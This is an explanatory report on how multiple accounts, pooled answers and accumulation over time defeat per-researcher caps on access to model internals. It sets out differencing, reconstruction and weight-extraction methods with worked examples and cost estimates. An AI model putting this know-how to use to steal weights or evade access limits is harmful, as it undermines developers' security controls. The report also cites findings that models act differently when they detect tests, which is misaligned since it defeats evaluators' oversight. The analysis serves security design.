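# How multiple accounts, collusion and combined queries defeat per-researcher limits on access to AI model internals

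## What internal access is and how it is limited

Internal access to an AI model is permission to read or change the model's internal computations, beyond seeing its final text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable language models closed, running them on company servers while outsiders send text and get text back. Researchers who study how these models work want to see more. A company could show them more through an interface and cap how much each researcher may take, so that nobody collects enough to copy the model. But such a cap counts each researcher separately, and the answers can be combined. One actor can open several accounts, several researchers can pool what they have, and a patient researcher can keep collecting over time.

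### What a model computes on the way to an answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which computes a new list for every token. The list that one layer computes for one token is called an activation, or activation vector, and in a large model it holds thousands of numbers. The weights are the fixed numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer transforms its input. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how the layers fit together can run their own copy of the model.

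After its last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. Some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities, which at any one position in the text differ from the logits only by a constant that all tokens share. A gradient measures how much a result, such as one token's logit, would change in response to a small change in each weight or activation. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and researchers use them to trace which internal numbers an answer depends on.

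Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers, often with a tool called a probe. To build one, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts that look like safety tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, records the activations, and finds a pattern that separates the two sets. The researcher can then look for that pattern in new activations, regardless of what the model writes.

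Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains why internal access matters for safety testing. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is concerned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave better in tests. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. Written reasoning reveals only part of this awareness. Anthropic used probes and a tool that puts activations into words to study its Claude Mythos Preview model, and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the text. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it would use the access it is asking for, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic.

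Researchers could instead study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope the findings carry over to closed models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven models from four families by deleting parts of the input one at a time and measuring how the answer shifted. Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed on which parts of the input had produced it. The experiments also give a reason for caution about internals, because attention patterns, which interpretability researchers often inspect, were very similar across models but only weakly predicted which inputs drove the answer.

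### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the output, sometimes including the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds limited access to internals, such as logits, log-probabilities or some activations, and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see all activations, gradients and logits, and change the model's internal states. Each step makes testing more accurate. For example, an evaluator with log-probabilities can estimate directly how likely an answer is, while a black-box tester has to sample repeatedly.

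A taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, took up the scheme in May 2026. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3, which Charnock and colleagues coined for packages that combine black-, grey- or white-box access with increasing amounts of documentation.

The line between grey-box and white-box access is blurry for activations. Charnock and colleagues class viewing inner activations as grey-box access, but leave it out of their AL2 package. Hurel and colleagues put partial access to selected activations at AL2 and full access at AL3, which also includes the weights. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that a developer can offer some white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its servers. A service that returned a limited number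 of activations and kept the weights on the developer's servers would count as grey-box under both classifications.

### Who has internal access now

Very few outsiders can read the internals of a closed frontier model. Chlenski and colleagues note that the interfaces of most widely used models expose log-probabilities at best. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Evaluators also had little time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

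Access widened during 2026, though mostly to text and documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. By September the heads of several developers had promised to host "embedded assessments", which GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic then gave METR employee-level access to internal systems, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). This access is broad, but it does not amount to a stated right to read activations.

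On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Only Goodfire's pilot clearly involves access to model internals. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and analyse model internals with its own platform. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

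The other pilots show how closely OpenAI controls its guests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for that nonprofit laboratory:

- Its staff work on site for six weeks, on devices that OpenAI provides, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought.
- OpenAI approves each member of staff and decides on any request for further access.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information.

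Transluce itself says this access is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

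These controls restrict who has access, where and when. They suit a team of six working on site at OpenAI, but would be hard to extend to several hundred academics at their own universities. **No developer of a closed frontier model publicly offers a metered service through which many academics can read activations.** A per-researcher cap on activations is therefore still only a proposal, and nobody has published a case of one failing. The evidence about how caps fail comes from text interfaces and private databases, so any conclusion about model internals is an inference.

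### What a cap protects

A developer that opened such a service would want to protect the weights first. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers prevents that kind of leak, but some risk remains because the model's answers carry information about its weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimensions, and that activations and gradients make it easier to recover internal parameters.

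A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training its own model on the first model's outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through automated querying. The third concern is confidential data, since models memorise some of the text they are trained on. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

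Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each of these and other risks. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft (a working copy, through stolen weights or distillation) | Medium | High |
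| Capability reconstruction (enough know-how to build a similar model) | Low | Medium |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium |
| Weaponisation (using the model to do real harm) | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Credential compromise (stolen logins) | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts its approval) | Medium | Not applicable |

The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts in a project that Google supported. The "high" rating for theft by reading internals covers everything from a few selected activations to the complete weights, and it is based on direct copying of weights and theft of the architecture. It is therefore of little use for judging the risk from a researcher who receives a thousand activations but no weights. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 access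 unlikely to pose significant security risks, but their AL2 package excludes activations.

The last row contains the warning most relevant to caps. Under querying, Hurel and colleagues list long-term systematic access that enables "cumulative and persistent information extraction". They classify this as a risk of access that outlasts its approval, but a researcher with valid access can also accumulate information by storing every answer from the first day. There is also no obvious reason to treat the risk as "not applicable" to reading internals, since activations are as easy to save as text and each one holds thousands of numbers.

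### Limits, and three ways round them

A limit of 1,000 activation vectors per researcher would be ample for some studies but would cover only a single sentence in others. In a model with 60 layers, a full record of one sixteen-token sentence uses 960 vectors. A researcher training a probe might instead take one vector from one layer for each prompt, so the same limit would cover 1,000 prompts.

The developer also has to decide whether the allowance resets. A rate limit caps what one party may request or receive in each period, such as 1,000 vectors a month. A query budget caps the total, so a party with a budget of 1,000 vectors gets no more after that. Rate limits keep servers from overloading and slow a collector down, but they don't limit how much the collector can eventually gather. They also hinder honest users. Charnock and colleagues observe that the rate limits on commercial interfaces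 may keep evaluators from gathering enough samples for statistically significant results.

Every limit needs a unit of accounting, which is what the developer counts each answer against. It may be an account, a person, a project, an institution or everyone together. "Per researcher" suggests a limit on people, but a computer system tracks accounts. Unless the developer checks who is behind each account, a per-researcher limit is in practice applied per account.

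Now suppose that 5,000 vectors are enough to learn something the developer wants to keep secret. There are three ways to get them.

- **One actor with many accounts.** Someone registers five accounts under different names and draws 1,000 vectors from each. Accounts that look independent but answer to one actor are Sybil accounts. An intruder who has stolen the logins of five real researchers is in the same position.
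- **Several real people pooling answers.** Five researchers, each with one genuine account, each take their 1,000 vectors and put them in a shared folder. This is collusion, whether or not anyone means harm.
- **One person accumulating answers over time.** If the limit resets every month, one researcher with one account has 5,000 vectors after five months.

Which of these a limit stops depends on its unit and on whether it resets.

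| Limit of 1,000 vectors | One actor, five accounts | Five people pooling | One person, five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per account, monthly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Per account, no reset | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Per verified person, no reset | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Per institution, no reset | Holds if all accounts sit at one institution | Holds if all five work at one institution | Holds |
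| Everyone together, no reset | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Only the limit in the last row holds against all three, but it makes the whole research community share 1,000 vectors, which one person could use up on a single sentence. The limit per verified person depends on the developer being able to tell people apart reliably, which is a separate problem.

Of the three routes, only Sybil accounts require dishonesty, since someone must lie about who they are or steal a login. Pooling and accumulating are common in ordinary science. Co-authors share data, projects run for years, and a journal that asks authors to publish their activations so that others can check the results would put every author's 1,000 vectors in one place.

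## How harmless answers add up

Researchers who pool their answers can work out things that none of them could learn alone. Computer scientists have studied this problem in databases of personal information, where an organisation wants to publish facts about a group without exposing any member of it. They have proved how fast information can accumulate and have tested attacks on commercial systems. The evidence below comes from such databases, so applying it to model internals is an inference.

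### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose a developer thinks single activations are too revealing and returns only averages over at least 50 different prompts. One researcher asks for the mean activation over 100 prompts. A colleague at another university asks for the mean over 99 of the same prompts. Both requests obey the rule, and each uses one vector of a 1,000-vector allowance. If m₁₀₀ and m₉₉ are the two means, the activation for the missing prompt is

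100 × m₁₀₀ − 99 × m₉₉

If one number in the vector has a mean of 0.50 over the 100 prompts, its total is 50. If its mean over the 99 prompts is 0.48, its total there is 47.52, so its value on the missing prompt is 2.48. The two researchers can repeat this subtraction for every number in the vector to recover the complete activation that the developer refused to give either of them.

Comparing aggregate counts to learn something about one person is called differencing. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's healthcare and receives regular counts of how many employees are being treated for cancer. If the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is being treated for cancer.

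Rounding the averages helps a little. If rounding moves each mean by at most 0.0005, the multiplication enlarges that error, so the recovered number can be off by as much as 0.1. But other colleagues can request other averages that include the same prompt, and the rounding errors will partly cancel when the results are combined. The developer therefore needs to know how much noise it takes to withstand a given amount of pooling.

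### How privacy losses combine

Differential privacy gives a precise answer for databases. It is a guarantee that answers barely depend on any one record, and a system achieves it by adding random noise. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller epsilon (ε) means a stronger privacy guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, often one in a million or less. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, one person's record can make any output at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

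Composition is how information accumulates across several answers. Under the basic composition rule, the epsilons add up, because if the noise in each answer is independent, the probabilities multiply, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. If 100 researchers each receive answers with an epsilon of 0.1 and pool them, the total is 10. The factor rises from 1.105 to e^10, or about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

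Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, note that this rule cannot be improved without allowing a larger delta. The worst case is very unlikely, though. In an example that Steinke works through, it happens only if the random errors in all the answers fall on the same side, and for 100 answers the chance of that is about one in 10^30. The advanced composition rule, which Cynthia Dwork and others proved in 2010, ignores such rare events in return for a slightly larger delta. For k answers that each have a delta of zero, the total is

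kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

If 100 colluders each have an epsilon of 0.1 and delta is 10⁻⁶, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 5.26, so the total epsilon is about 6.3. Steinke proves a slightly tighter bound, which gives 5.8.

Both rules give upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. For example, suppose a system holds one secret bit, a yes or a no, and returns the correct answer to each researcher with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). When ε is 0.1, each researcher gets the correct answer 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The last column of the table shows how often a majority vote among the colluders gets the secret right.

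| Colluders (epsilon 0.1 each) | Total by basic rule | Total by advanced rule (delta 10⁻⁶) | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 94% |

Both limits are valid, so a defender can use whichever is lower, which for small groups is the basic rule. Ten colluders gain little here, but a thousand answers that are almost worthless individually are together nearly enough to answer the question.

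### Colluders who react to each other's answers

A real colluder would ask a question and show the answer to a second, who would use it to choose the next question. Early composition theorems allowed for attackers who adapt like this, but only if each system finished its work before the next one started, so they did not cover several long conversations running at the same time. For example, a system might draw a random number at the start of a session and use it in every later answer. An attacker could break off that session, learn something in another, and return to the first with a better question.

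*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) explains the concern with the example of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Standard versions are safe when run one at a time but may not be when several run at once.

Differential privacy holds up better. Vadhan and Wang proved that when delta is zero for each system, colluders who interleave their questions in any order face the same limits as before. They showed that for any two databases that differ in one record, a single biased coin toss contains everything a session could reveal about which of the two the system holds. A simulator that sees only the result of the toss can play out the rest of the session convincingly, whatever the attacker asks. A hundred interleaved sessions therefore reveal no more than a hundred coin tosses, which the older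 theorems cover.

Their result was weaker when each system had a delta above zero, as the combined delta could then be larger than the simple sum by a factor of up to e raised to the total epsilon, or about 22,000 for the 100 colluders. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Lyu, 2022) closed this gap, as did Vadhan and Zhang independently in the same year. Lyu applies the theorem to analysts who each have a quota and coordinate their questions to one database, and the ordinary composition limit applies however they divide the work. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) extends the theorems to data that changes while the questions are coming in.

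So coordination does not make pooling worse than calculated if every answer carries properly calibrated noise. The calculations also use fresh noise for each person. If 100 researchers ask the same question and all get the same noisy answer, they gain nothing by sharing it. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) extends this idea to analysts with different budgets by designing their answers together, so that no group's pooled loss exceeds the largest single budget in it. According to *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025), any differentially private method can come within a constant factor of that limit. But this helps only when people want versions of the same answer, and researchers with different projects will mostly ask different questions.

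Per-party budgets are still common. *Big Bird* (2025) describes a web specification for ad measurement that relies mainly on them, even though it acknowledges that losses add up if the parties collude.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

The composition rules limit what colluders can learn. A 2003 result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim shows what colluders can learn when the noise is too small. As *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) explains, Dinur and Nissim modelled a database as a string of n bits, one for each person. A bit might record whether that person has a certain disease. An analyst may pick any subset of people and ask how many of their bits are 1. The system adds an error of at most a fixed amount E to each answer.

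Suppose a database records a 0 or a 1 for each of 1,000 people, and each published count of 1s is off by at most 10. An attacker with unlimited time could ask for the count in every possible subset and then look for any database that fits all the answers. That database can be wrong about at most 40 people, four times the maximum error. The people it wrongly marks with a 1 have a true count of zero, but their count in the attacker's database is the size of the group. Both counts must lie within 10 of the same published answer, so the group has at most 20 members. The same reasoning applies to the people wrongly marked with a 0.

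Nobody can ask about all 2^1000 subsets, but far fewer questions are enough. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) gives the practical version of the theorem, in which about n log² n questions allow an efficient reconstruction if the errors are well below √n. For 1,000 people that means tens of thousands of questions and errors well below 32, though the theorem gives only growth rates, not exact thresholds. The attacker treats each person's bit as an unknown between 0 and 1. Each answer limits the sum of some of these unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method, finds values that satisfy all the limits, and the attacker rounds each value to 0 or 1.

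*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes such an attack on Diffix, a commercial system that answered questions about private data and added noise to the results. Diffix added more noise to questions that took longer to describe, so the main difficulty was phrasing questions about random subsets compactly. Once the attackers found a way to do this, the linear program recovered the targeted data perfectly.

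*Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) draws two possible remedies from the theorem. A statistical office can increase the noise as it gives out more answers, or it can fix the noise and limit the number of answers. A query cap does the second. But the theorem applies to the total number of answers, regardless of who asked for them. A hundred people with a few hundred questions each can together get as much information as one person with tens of thousands, so the limit has to cover all answers given to all users.

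Publishing fewer answers gives defenders some protection, because many quite different databases may then fit those answers, and the attacker cannot tell which one is real.

### Independent releases from different institutions

Pooling can happen without anyone planning it. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in one city that each publish anonymised patient records. Both use k-anonymity, which means blurring details such as age and postcode until every patient looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Alice's employer knows her age, her postcode and that she visited both hospitals. She could be any of four patients in one release and any of six in the other. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer learns that Alice has it.

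Ganta and colleagues tested this on two sets of census records, Adult and IPUMS. They drew two samples from each set, with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With k set to 5, comparing the two releases exposed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. An attacker could narrow the occupation to four possibilities for more than 60% of the shared people in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. A third and a fourth release increased the exposure when k was small, but added little when k was large. The experiments assumed that an attacker can always find the group a person belongs to, which is true of some anonymisation methods and only roughly true of others.

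Neither hospital broke its own rules, and neither could have spotted the problem by checking only its own release. The same could happen with a model if each university had its own allowance. Two laboratories might publish average activations over overlapping sets of prompts, and a reader of both papers could subtract one average from the other without ever having an account.

Differential privacy handles independent releases better, because the privacy losses add up in a known way even if the institutions don't coordinate. The total still grows with every release, and someone has to track it.

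### Budgets that refill

Apple provides the best-documented case of accumulation over time. In 2016 it announced that its devices would add noise to data such as emoji use before sending it to the company. The user has the secret and the company collects the answers, the reverse of the AI case, but the answers add up in the same way.

Apple did not publish its settings, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took the software apart to find them. Each item sent to Apple had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is within the range that researchers commonly use. But the device could send several items a day:

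- two new words, at 2 each
- ten links into apps, at 1 each
- one emoji, at 1
- one search item, at 1

The four features together had a budget of 16 a day. Unused amounts carried over, so a user who typed no emoji for 20 days still had 20 days' worth of the emoji budget left. There was no lifetime limit, and over a year the permitted total would come to 5,840. The Mac version that Tang and colleagues studied allowed only 6 a day because the app links did not yet work there. iOS 10.1.1 allowed 14.

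Apple later published most of its settings in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which covers iOS 11 and lists an epsilon and a daily limit for six of the seven features it names. For emoji, it lists one contribution a day with an epsilon of 4, whereas Tang and colleagues had found an epsilon of 1. The overview gives no cap on the lifetime total, and Apple has not published one since. Apple acknowledges there that a large number of observations from one user could in theory reveal something about that user, but says that it attaches no identifiers to the data and deletes it after 18 months at most. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, published in 2025, describes how Apple was extending the method to its AI features, but gives neither an epsilon nor a limit on contributions.

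Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) tested how much a missing lifetime limit matters in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*. They simulated 150,000 users under Apple's emoji settings and tried to guess which of six skin tones each one used most. A random guess would be right 17% of the time. The attack was right 29% of the time after a week of daily reports and 64% after 180 days. These results assume the attacker knows how popular each emoji is, and without that knowledge accuracy after 180 days was only 31%. The attacker also needs to know which reports came from the same user, and Apple says it removes that information. Gadotti and colleagues reply that users then have to trust Apple, which this form of differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

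A developer that serves activations could not rely on removing identifiers, because researchers know which answers are theirs and can keep all of them. A researcher whose monthly allowance renews indefinitely is therefore closer to Gadotti's attacker, who has 180 days of linked reports, than to Apple's server.

Renewing a fixed budget is tempting because the budget eventually runs out and the service stops being useful. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal by Meta and Mozilla for measuring advertisements. Under the proposal, an advertiser who has used up its budget must wait for a refresh, which might come daily.

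### Hiding one record and hiding a whole model

These results all concern secrets about individuals, which weakens the comparison with AI models. Differential privacy hides each record but reveals patterns that many records share. Apple says it aims to learn about its users as a community without learning about any one of them. A model's owner has almost the opposite aim. The owner may be willing to let a researcher study individual activations closely, but does not want anyone to gather enough to reproduce the model.

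Treating each weight as a record does not solve this. Vadhan and Wang note that an epsilon of 0.1 for one record becomes 0.1 × k for a group of k records. For a model with a billion weights, the epsilon for all the weights together is 100 million, which provides no protection. To get a meaningful guarantee for all the weights together, the developer would have to add so much noise that two completely different models gave similar answers, and those answers would be useless for research.

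Differential privacy is even less suited to preventing distillation. Someone who trains a new model on the old one's outputs needs its general behaviour, not the exact value of any weight, and differential privacy is designed to preserve that kind of broad pattern. Of the things a developer wants to protect, only confidential training data closely resembles the database problem, because one patient's notes in the training set are one record.

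The attacks do not apply directly to model internals either. Dinur and Nissim's method relies on each answer being a sum of unknown bits. A model's weights are not bits, and they affect an activation through many layers of calculations that are not sums, so the same linear program would not recover them. However, an activation contains thousands of numbers while a database count is only one, and a service that returned exact activations would have no noise for an attacker to overcome. It would also have no epsilon, so a developer could not use the totals of 10 or 6.3 to decide how many vectors are safe to release. That depends on how many exact answers it takes to solve for the model's weights, which is a separate mathematical problem.

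## Recovering weights from pooled internal queries

Much of the work inside a model is multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights, called a matrix. Anyone who sees enough input lists and their matching outputs can solve for the weights. A single matrix requires a definite number of these pairs, so a group that cannot work out the weights may get all of them when one more person joins.

### Three researchers and six weights

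Suppose a matrix W has two rows and three columns, so it contains six secret weights. It turns a list of three inputs, x, into a list of two outputs, y = Wx. Three researchers may each make one query.

| Researcher | Input x | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Ben | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Chloe | (1, 0, 1) | (5, 1) |

The first row of W has three unknown weights, (a, b, c). Ana's answer gives a + b = 1 and Ben's gives b + c = 2. With two equations and three unknowns, b could still be anything. If b is −1, the row is (2, −1, 3), and if b is 100, it is (−99, 100, −98). Chloe's answer adds a + c = 5, and only (2, −1, 3) fits all three equations. The same three queries show that the second row is (0, 4, 1). Any two of the researchers would have too few equations to recover either row.

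Ana and Ben can still predict the output for any combination of their own inputs. For example, (1, 2, 1) is the sum of their two inputs, so its output must be (3, 9), and Chloe would have added nothing by asking about it. Only independent inputs, meaning inputs that nobody can build from the others, help recover the weights.

Solving for a matrix with d inputs generally takes d independent input–output pairs, however many outputs it has, because each pair supplies one equation for every row. Some open models with 70 billion weights have layers with 8,192 inputs. If each researcher may take 1,000 pairs, it takes nine researchers to collect enough for one such matrix. If the limit is 1,000 vectors and the developer counts the input and output separately, each researcher gets only 500 pairs and the group needs 17 people.

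Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, solved equations like these for two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They studied a privacy scheme in which the server keeps the weights secret but sends the user the input and output activations of each linear layer, so that the user's computer can do the steps between linear layers. To protect the weights, the server shuffles the numbers in every vector. The researchers repeated the same prompt, which produced vectors with almost equal numbers, and matched those numbers to put all the vectors in a common order. They could then solve for the weights one layer at a time.

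The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2, at an estimated cost of under a dollar per model. It used 16 times as many queries as each model's largest dimension because nearly identical inputs make the equations hard to solve accurately. The copies were rough at first. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 21.1, compared with 47.9 for the copy, but at most six minutes of further training brought the copy to 21.2.

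This is the closest published test of what a generous activation service would expose, and it shows that the number of people an attacker needs depends heavily on whether a cap counts vectors or queries. Each query returned vectors from every layer. GPT-2 has 48 linear layers of the kinds that Li and colleagues attacked, so 49,000 queries yield about 2.4 million input vectors. With a cap of 1,000 vectors per person, an attacker would need about 2,400 people, but with a cap of 1,000 queries, only about 50. If the service returned unshuffled activations from varied prompts, the attacker might not need the factor of 16, which would reduce the 50 to about four. But both models are very small by current standards, and Li and colleagues warn that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow.

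### The last layer of a commercial model

An attacker can learn about a model's last layer without seeing any activations. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to OpenAI models that were then commercially available, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

A language model reduces a prompt to a final activation of h numbers, where h is the model's width, or hidden dimension. It then multiplies this activation by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits. Pythia-1.4B, an open model, has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each of its logit vectors has about 50,000 numbers but is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of W, so the vectors all lie in a 2,048-dimensional space. Similarly, points on a tilted sheet of paper have three coordinates but lie on a two-dimensional surface.

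The attacker collects logit vectors for many random prompts and computes their rank, which is the number of independent vectors among them. The rank rises with each new vector until it reaches the model's width. Rounding errors keep it from stopping exactly there, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how far the vectors spread in each direction. For Pythia-1.4B, the spread dropped sharply at almost exactly 2,048, the model's width. If each researcher could take 1,000 logit vectors, two of them would have 2,000 between them, too few to show where the rank stops. A third researcher would bring the total to 3,000, which is more than the width.

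Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models with known widths, and for five of them the estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 dimensions instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757.

The same calculation recovers the last layer, W, only up to an unknown h-by-h matrix G, so the attacker gets W × G instead of W. A model that used W × G as its last layer and adjusted its final activations to cancel G would give exactly the same logits. The attacker therefore learns which space the logits occupy but not the individual weights.

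Internal access could remove that ambiguity. An attacker with both the final activations and the logits for h independent prompts could solve for W directly, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe. The data could come from two researchers using the same public set of test prompts, one studying logits and the other final activations. Neither would have enough to solve for W alone.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this to bring other tokens into the top five and piece together the full logit vector. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths.

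| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many of these score-changing queries a user could make for each prompt. They pointed out that Sybil accounts would defeat this limit unless the provider pooled the queries of all its users, which creates privacy risks.

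The practical damage was small. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) independently reported the same leak and argued that knowing a model's width does not let a competitor fully recover its last layer or improve their own model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

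Commercial access to log-probabilities had narrowed by 2025 but had not ended. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a way to get the log-probability of any chosen token from OpenAI's interface, using several queries for each value. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. The 2024 attack is therefore mostly unavailable to paying customers. A research service that returned logits would make it possible again, because the low rank comes from the shape of the model, not from a flaw in OpenAI's interface.

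Finlayson and colleagues also worked out the cost of learning more about the last layer. Most models rescale the final activation to a standard length, which puts it on a sphere, and the last layer stretches that sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. Finding the ellipse removes roughly half of the ambiguity in G, but it takes about d²/2 logit vectors, where d is the width, while finding the width takes only about d. For babbage-002, finding the ellipse would take 1.2 million vectors and about $1,000. For a model with a width of 8,192, it would take 33.6 million vectors and over $16 million. The calculation for the larger model would also take thousands of years with the best method they tried.

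Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked beyond the next token in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built large tables with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations, and found that these tables were also close to low rank in a wide range of open models. They could write a plausible continuation of one prompt by combining the model's answers to unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. A developer who reviews researchers' prompts for suspicious topics might therefore miss what the answers could be used for.

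Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, then proved that a learner with access to logits can efficiently copy the behaviour of any model whose logit tables are close enough to low rank. Real models do not yet meet that condition. The theorem needs the approximation error to fall steeply as the rank rises, but in the open model they measured, a tenfold increase in rank cut the error by only about a fifth. A simplified version of the method, which is a form of distillation, produced readable but clumsy children's stories when tried on a model with eight million weights.

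### Why gradients can reveal more per query

If a model's single output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is the list of weights, so one gradient reveals the whole model. Without gradients, an attacker needs as many queries as there are inputs.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so its gradient is constant there. At the border between two regions, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes by exactly that unit's weights. An attacker who finds the borders can therefore recover the weights one unit at a time. This takes on the order of h log h gradient queries for h hidden units. An attacker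 who sees only outputs needs roughly d times as many queries, where d is the number of inputs.

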